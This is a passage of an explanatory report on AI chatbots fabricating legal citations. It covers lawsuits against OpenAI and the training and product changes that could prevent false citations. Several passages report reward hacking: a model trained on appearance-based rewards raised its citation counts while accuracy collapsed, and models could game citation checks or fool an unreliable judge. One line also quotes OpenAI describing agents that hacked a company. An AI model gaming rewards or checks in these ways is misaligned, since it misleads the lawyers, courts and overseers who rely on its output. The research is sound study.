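A better rule would require signers to do something that is difficult without checking their citations. Roberts mentions a "Hyperlink Rule" intended to force lawyers to make this check. If every citation had to link to the decision, a signer who cited a fabricated case would have nothing to link to. Courts would need an exception for genuine cases available only in paid databases, and the rule would not catch a misrepresented case. But the links would give the judge and the opponent a quick way to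 read what the signer cited.

### Why the makers of the tools do not pay

Rule 11 lets a judge penalize lawyers, law firms and parties. In *Mata*, Judge Castel could fine Schwartz for using cases that ChatGPT invented, but OpenAI was not a party and no one had brought a claim against it. To make a vendor pay, someone has to bring a separate lawsuit and show that the vendor broke a legal duty.

A sanctioned lawyer who sued the vendor would have a weak case, because the vendor would reply that the lawyer had a duty to check the citations and that the terms of use said so. A customer who bought a product on a promise of hallucination-free citations might do better. The opponent who has to answer a false filing differs from both because it never accepted the chatbot's terms.

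### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

That is the position of Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, which sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, and her lawyer told her the release she had signed made this impossible.

According to Nippon, she uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and its output was that he had. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. The National Law Review recounts that ChatGPT allegedly generated the argument that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The judge denied the motion on February 13, 2025. Kalish reports that, by Nippon's account, she then filed two lawsuits with more than 60 filings, all written by ChatGPT.

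Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practiced law without a license. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI* (2026). The compensation comes to about $5,000 per filing, which gives a rough idea of the cost of answering such litigation. Kalish's account includes only one fabricated citation, so most of the alleged harm would have occurred even if every cited case had been real.

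OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit on May 18, according to the technology company JetStream. It argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that the judge in her own cases should deal with any bad arguments. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* adds that OpenAI pointed to its terms, in which users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that two of the claims require.

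Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tools. It alleges that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. It also quotes OpenAI's report on AI agents that hacked another company, in which OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

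Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT as legal help and then describes it as a mere predictor of words. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since a law book can also help people without intending anything. OpenAI's harder problem is that the company itself can have knowledge and intentions, whether or not ChatGPT can.

Nippon may have made its case harder to win by relying on an Illinois law against the practice of law by unlicensed persons. Kalish calls a newer Illinois law, from 1917, the obvious fit because it forbids corporations to provide legal services. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, and the court had not ruled on the motion to dismiss.

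### A customer's suit and a New York bill

On July 7, 2026, the owner of a California bridal design business sued OpenAI as a paying customer. *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (Daily Journal, 2026) describes the complaint in *Craddock v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT wrote confidentiality agreements that she sent to manufacturers, and she says they protected her less than she had believed. In a session from midnight to 5 a.m., she also had the chatbot "sign" contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information secret.

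She accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting what ChatGPT can do, failing to warn customers that its advice is unreliable, violating consumer protection laws, and breaking the contract the chatbot signed. Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, told the newspaper that the court would weigh the alleged defect against how fixing it would affect the product. The court would also consider whether the customer used the product properly and whether the warnings were sufficient. Whether warnings were sufficient could matter for false citations too, because experiments suggest that a general notice that AI makes mistakes has little effect.

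New York legislators were considering a more direct approach when Nippon sued. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*, an article on the website Legal.io, reports that their bill would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. The bill's effect would depend on what counts as posing. Barring chatbots only from calling themselves lawyers would not stop them from inventing cases, while barring any answer that normally requires a lawyer would force companies to block a large share of legal questions.

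### Better products or fewer answers?

The argument for vendor liability is that the vendor can prevent the error most cheaply. One company can add a citation lookup for millions of users, many of whom don't know they need one. At present the company saves the cost of the lookup, while signers, opponents and courts bear the losses from invented citations. Liability would also compensate opponents when the person who filed the papers can't.

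Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) argues that *Nippon* is a case about product design. On this view, ChatGPT's failure was the lack of a built-in limit to keep it from moving from legal information to practicing law, not a hallucination, and neither accuracy nor disclaimers would have fixed it.

One problem with using licensing laws against false citations is that a chatbot has no license even if its legal advice is perfect. If OpenAI lost a suit on that ground, it could protect itself from the next one by refusing to answer legal questions, but not by making its citations more accurate. Claims over defects or misleading advertising, like some of those in *Craddock*, give a company more reason to improve its citations, because fewer errors mean fewer successful suits.

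Refusals would hurt the many tenants and debtors who have nobody else to ask, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in calling ChatGPT a tool for access to justice. The history of the licensing laws supports both sides. Kalish quotes an 1841 Illinois decision that justified limits on who may practice as protection against the "ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". By the late 1800s, corporations were doing legal work without lawyers, so the limits also protected lawyers' income from competition.

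Blocking the big chatbots would not stop people from using AI in court. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a downloaded model, often with no search tool and no company to sue. Some litigants would switch to those models and file more false citations than before.

A narrower form of liability could keep most of the benefit. A company could be liable if its product presents a case as real when a routine lookup would have failed to find it. It would be safe from such claims if the product runs the lookup and marks every case it can't confirm. People could still ask legal questions, and the company would have a reason to fix the error that is easiest to check. The person who signs a filing would still be responsible for real cases that it misrepresents. Such a law would not have helped Nippon much, since most of its complaint is about filings that should never have existed.

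## Changes to training and products that would prevent false citations

Liability would help only if AI companies know how to prevent false citations. They can train a model to guess less, or build a product that keeps its guesses out of the draft. Researchers have tested the training methods mostly on trivia questions. Fewer have tested the product changes, but some of these rule out an error by design, so their effects are easier to predict.

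### Making a mistake cost more than an abstention

Kalai and colleagues, who argue that ordinary grading rewards guessing, propose a scoring rule with a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The result is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points.

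| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.0 | Abstain |
| 50% | −4.0 | Abstain |
| 80% | −1.0 | Abstain |
| 90% | 0 | Either |
| 95% | +0.5 | Answer |
| 99% | +0.9 | Answer |

A confidence threshold of 90% suits a lawyer for whom a wrong citation is nine times as bad as a needless lookup, but it is too low for a whole brief. If a model is exactly 90% sure of each of 15 citations, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 79%. Lowering that chance to 5% requires a threshold of about 99.7%, which corresponds to a penalty of about 290 points per mistake.

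Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold, as some exams do for people. Developers would then not have to agree on the correct penalty, and a single model could do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. They also want the rule in the benchmarks that companies compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence.

Some tests already penalize mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes an index of factual recall that runs from −100 to 100, where a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right. At first the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 44, a large improvement, but this does not show that models have learned to abstain. If the index is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, a model could score 44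 by answering everything and getting 72% right, or by getting 44% right and abstaining on the rest.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests retrieval products with a penalty of 4 points for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. The products receive no information about the penalty, so the test measures how readily they abstain as sold. A law firm could compare research tools in the same way before buying one.

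### Models abstain when invited, but not at the right moments

Stating the threshold does not make a model follow it. Kalai and colleagues later tested their rule on four leading models, as Moon describes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answers.

Moon put short factual questions to twelve versions of small, downloadable models. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the added line affected abstention far more than the threshold did.

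Moon then trained one of the models, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain according to the threshold, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 it scored no better than a model that always abstains. A single trial with Qwen2.5-7B went better, so the method may work on some models.

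The abstention was also easy to switch off by accident. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the share of questions that the first trained version answered at 0.75 rose from 1% to over 90%. A lawyer who asks for a short answer could disable such a safeguard without knowing it exists.

Another method is to train the model to state its confidence and let software use that figure to decide whether to show the answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model loses 0.24 points on average by stating 60% confidence and 0.36 by stating 95%. The average loss is always smallest when the stated confidence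 matches the actual chance of being right. According to Moon, this research found that training with a confidence threshold in the prompt had almost no effect on the model's decisions, while applying a threshold to its stated confidence afterwards improved results.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports a test of such a filter. An added component scored 10,705 answers, of which about 80% were right. It rejected 82.1% of the wrong answers and accepted 76.1% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, the user would therefore see about 61 right ones and 4 wrong ones, and the filter would hold back 19 right ones and 16 wrong ones. If it worked as well on citations, most lawyers would accept doing slightly more than one needless lookup for each wrong citation it removed.

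The filter might not work as well on citations, because a filter adjusted for one kind of question can fail on another. Moon adjusted one on a set of trivia questions and applied it to a different set. At a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than showing no answers. A legal filter adjusted on well-known federal cases could likewise let through too many false citations to obscure state cases, so the company would have to test it on both.

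AbstentionBench, a 2025 comparison across twenty datasets cited by Demir, found that training models to reason step by step can make them worse at abstaining. This is probably because such training usually rewards a correct final answer but not an admission that none is available. That is a problem for legal research, where companies advertise reasoning as a way to reduce errors. Developers could keep the benefits of reasoning and still reward abstention, for example by including unanswerable questions in the training. They would have to set the reward carefully, because in research cited by Moon, models trained this way ended up always abstaining.

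### Rewarding citations that exist

Training can also target citations directly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Naboulsi points out that a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't check it, and that most training processes skip the check because it takes a lot of resources.

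In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a small model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it only for the appearance of its responses, measured by citations, legal jargon and length. The average number of citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per response, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. The model had mostly stopped giving the required "yes" or "no", probably because its longer text reached the length limit first. In one set of the trained model's responses, every case name they extracted passed a check for plausible format, but only a search of a case database could have shown which cases were real.

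Several projects have built such a search into the reward:

- *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) gives a model up to half a point if the laws it cites are among those supplied with the question. It can earn up to a full point more for citing the right ones.
- *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model that writes research reports. It rewards the share of citations that lead to a stored passage, and uses another language model to judge whether the passages support the claims.
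- Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, include a reward for citing Chinese statutes that really exist.

If training rewards a model only for citing cases that exist, the model can earn the reward by citing the same famous case in every answer. It can also avoid penalties by citing nothing, much as the models in the Taiwanese test often appealed to "the relevant provisions" without naming one. *DR Tulu* addresses this by giving no credit for a claim that needs a citation and lacks one. Judging whether the source supports the claim should stop a model from reusing one famous case, but only if the judge is reliable. Verma found that models often accept the wrong page and invent a reason for doing so. Training a model against a judge like that could teach it to write claims that fool the judge.

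There is little evidence yet on how much these rewards reduce fabrication. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the model's score for applying the right statutes rose from 0.315 to 0.667 after ordinary training on worked examples, and then to 0.689 after the reward stage. The reward for real statutes was only one of six auxiliary rewards in that stage, so its contribution was probably small. The system also drops each of these rewards once the overall score stops improving, which could happen while the model still invents statutes. To prevent fabrication, a developer should keep that reward in place and report the number of invented statutes separately.

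*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes going further for case law by training models with a verifier that checks whether the cited case exists and whether the quotation from it is accurate. Current software could perform both checks, but the paper does not show how well a model trained this way would draft a brief.

The lookups should be affordable. Sahoo and Shenk's training used about 15,000 answers. If each had been a legal document with eleven citations, like those in the ChatGPT experiment, checking them all would have taken about 170,000 lookups. That is too many to run on a service that charges per search, but easy for a company with its own copy of a case database, such as Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis.

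Even a successful reward would make fabrication less frequent without ruling it out. To rule it out, someone has to change the product.

### Taking the citation out of the model's hands

A drafting tool can prevent fabricated citations by having ordinary software write them instead of the model. The model picks a document from the database, and the software inserts the name, volume and page from that document's record. A citation made this way can't point to a nonexistent case or combine one case's name with another's volume and page.

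*ATTRICITE* (2026) tests a similar design for scientific papers. A small model sees a passage with a missing citation and has five actions to search for and inspect papers. It must then choose one of the papers it has retrieved, so it can't invent one, though it may choose the wrong one. LexisNexis's linked citations are the closest commercial example in law. They did not prevent false answers in the test by Magesh and colleagues, because an answer can link to a real document and still describe it inaccurately.

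The main drawback is that the tool can't cite cases missing from its database. Liu and colleagues blame some of their checkers' failures on gaps in freely available legal data, so a tool limited to a free database such as CourtListener would leave out some genuine cases. The tool could let users add these by hand and visibly mark them, but users could then also add a fake case from another chatbot. The tool would also have to search the draft for case names in ordinary sentences, since a model can write "as the court held in *Varghese*" without using the citation function.

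The same idea works for quotations. The model chooses where a passage begins and ends, and the software copies the words from the decision. If the database records page breaks, the software can also fill in the pincite. This would have prevented the three invented quotations in *Farris*, though probably not the false descriptions of the two cases. There is no need to test whether copied text matches its source, but it would be worth testing how often models choose a misleading passage, such as a sentence from a dissent.

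Later editing, for example with a program like Grammarly, can undo the benefit. A tool could lock each quotation, but the lock would disappear when someone pasted the text into another program. The software would therefore have to compare every quotation with its source again just before filing.

### Putting the source in front of the reader

None of this stops a system from misrepresenting a real case. To address that, Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that a system keep a ledger of its claims before it writes the final answer. The system would list every statement that could change what the user does, attach possible sources, check whether they support it, and remove or narrow unsupported statements. Lawyers could see the ledger as a table of claims and exact sources, while members of the public would get a plain explanation of what the answer assumes and what they still have to confirm.

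The central step of this proposal depends on software that still makes many mistakes when judging whether a source supports a claim, so readers need to be able to check too. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources helped only modestly, and most participants never opened one. Showing the passage beside the claim should help more because readers wouldn't have to click, although the experiment did not test this.

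Readers can ignore a passage as easily as a link. A passage can also mislead them if the tool shows only the sentence that seems to support the claim. The outcome of *Anthony*, shown alone, could have misled Farris's lawyer, so the tool should also show the court's reasons and whether the case is still good law.

### Marks and logs outside the tool

Lawyers often send each other drafts, as the two firms in *Lacey* did, and the recipient doesn't see warnings that the tool displayed only on screen. A tool could write the warnings into the exported file, for example by highlighting each citation and adding "case found, holding not checked". The K&L Gates lawyers would then have known that AI was involved and that nobody had confirmed the citations.

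Users can delete such marks in seconds, and some would do so to make the draft look finished, especially if the software also marks many sound citations. But someone who deletes a warning about a specific case would struggle to claim later that they had no reason to doubt it. It is unclear whether marks also make honest lawyers check more. A firm could test this by exporting half of its drafts with marks and half without, then counting the false citations left in the final versions.

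A log would record which documents the tool retrieved, which ones the user opened, and when. It would prevent few errors directly, but a supervising lawyer could check it before signing and see, for example, that nobody had opened eight of the twenty cited cases. It would also help establish what happened after a mistake. The judges in *Farris* could have learned whether CoCounsel had retrieved the two cases it misdescribed. In *Mata*, a log with times would have shown when Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

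A lawyer can open a document without reading it, and a hurried one could click through twenty cases in a minute. Logs also create a risk for clients, because a list of searches can reveal a legal strategy. Firms could reduce that risk by keeping the log on their own computers and recording only the documents, not the prompts.

### Which change addresses which error

In the table, "prevents" applies only to text that nobody changes after it leaves the tool. "Exposes" means a reader who looks can see that a citation is wrong or unchecked.

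| Change | Non-existent case | Name mismatch | Wrong pincite | Misquotation | Misrepresented case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring that penalizes mistakes | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Measured on trivia, mixed results |
| Filter on the model's confidence | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Measured, but not on drafts of briefs |
| Reward for citations found in a database | Reduces | Reduces | No effect | No effect | No effect | Tried with statutes, separate effect unknown |
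| Citation inserted from the database | Prevents | Prevents | No effect | No effect | No effect | Follows from the design |
| Quotation copied from the decision | No effect | No effect | Prevents, if pages are recorded | Prevents | No effect | Follows from the design |
| Passage shown beside each claim | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Measured for links only |
| Marks in the exported file | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Expected |
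| Log of documents opened | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Expected |

If a company can make only one change, it should have software insert the citations from a database. That would prevent the kind of error that most often gets people into trouble, and it doesn't depend on the model detecting gaps in its own knowledge. The next change should be to have software copy quotations, because it can use the same database. Misrepresented cases will remain the hardest problem, since every change that addresses them depends on an imperfect model or on a person reading the cases.

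### Professions without a complete register

Case law is unusually easy to check because courts number their decisions and keep copies. Most journal articles cited by researchers and doctors have an identifier anyone can look up, but no single database covers the books, theses and reports they also cite.

Fabricated references are common there too. Naboulsi cites older studies in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its academic references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a reprint from *Nature*, reports that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong in a test without internet access, though it fabricated or muddled half as many as GPT-4o. The tests differ too much to show a trend.

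Looking up references in a database to check that they exist becomes less useful as the database gets less complete. Suppose a report has 100 references and five are fabricated. If the database holds 90% of the genuine sources, about 15 references won't be found, and about a third of those will be fabricated. If it holds only 60%, about 43 won't be found, and about one in nine of those will be fabricated. Many people would stop investigating the missing references long before they reached the fabricated ones.

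Developers can train models to abstain without a register. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on about 200 invented species of microbes and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The models still described the invented species in 33.6% of their replies. The rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for the worst model, so some developers have largely solved this version of the problem. But all the names were invented, so a model that always answered "NA" would have had a perfect score.

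Medicine has little evidence on which remedies work. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, included 21 sources, but only five were empirical studies or tests of models. The others were mostly reviews and opinion articles.

In 2025, Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report to the Australian government on a system for penalizing welfare recipients. The report cited nonexistent academic works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed the errors after the government had published the report. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o model.

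A lookup could have caught the invented quotation, because Australian judgments are public. It could probably also have caught most of the invented academic works, but it would have helped less with sources such as internal government documents, which are not in any public register.

Tools that take citations and quotations from stored documents would work for all of these sources. They need only a folder of the documents the writers used, not a database of everything published. If a source is not in the folder, the tool can't cite it. The government could enforce the same limit without special software by requiring consultants to deliver a copy of every cited source with the relevant passage marked, much as the Texas lawyer required printouts from his staff. This would take some time and may raise copyright questions, but it would make a fabricated reference hard to overlook.

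People are also less likely to check citations outside the courts. In a lawsuit, the opposing side benefits from finding a fake case, but a client who has paid for a report usually wants to use it. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, note that a convincing error can survive review, get published and shape a decision even if nothing goes wrong at any single stage. They collected 9,705 entries on AI incidents from public databases and classified the reported responses, but their data does not show which responses prevented a repeat. A refund compensates the client for a bad report, but to prevent another, the firm has to change how it handles sources. The client can't tell whether it has done so without checking the references.
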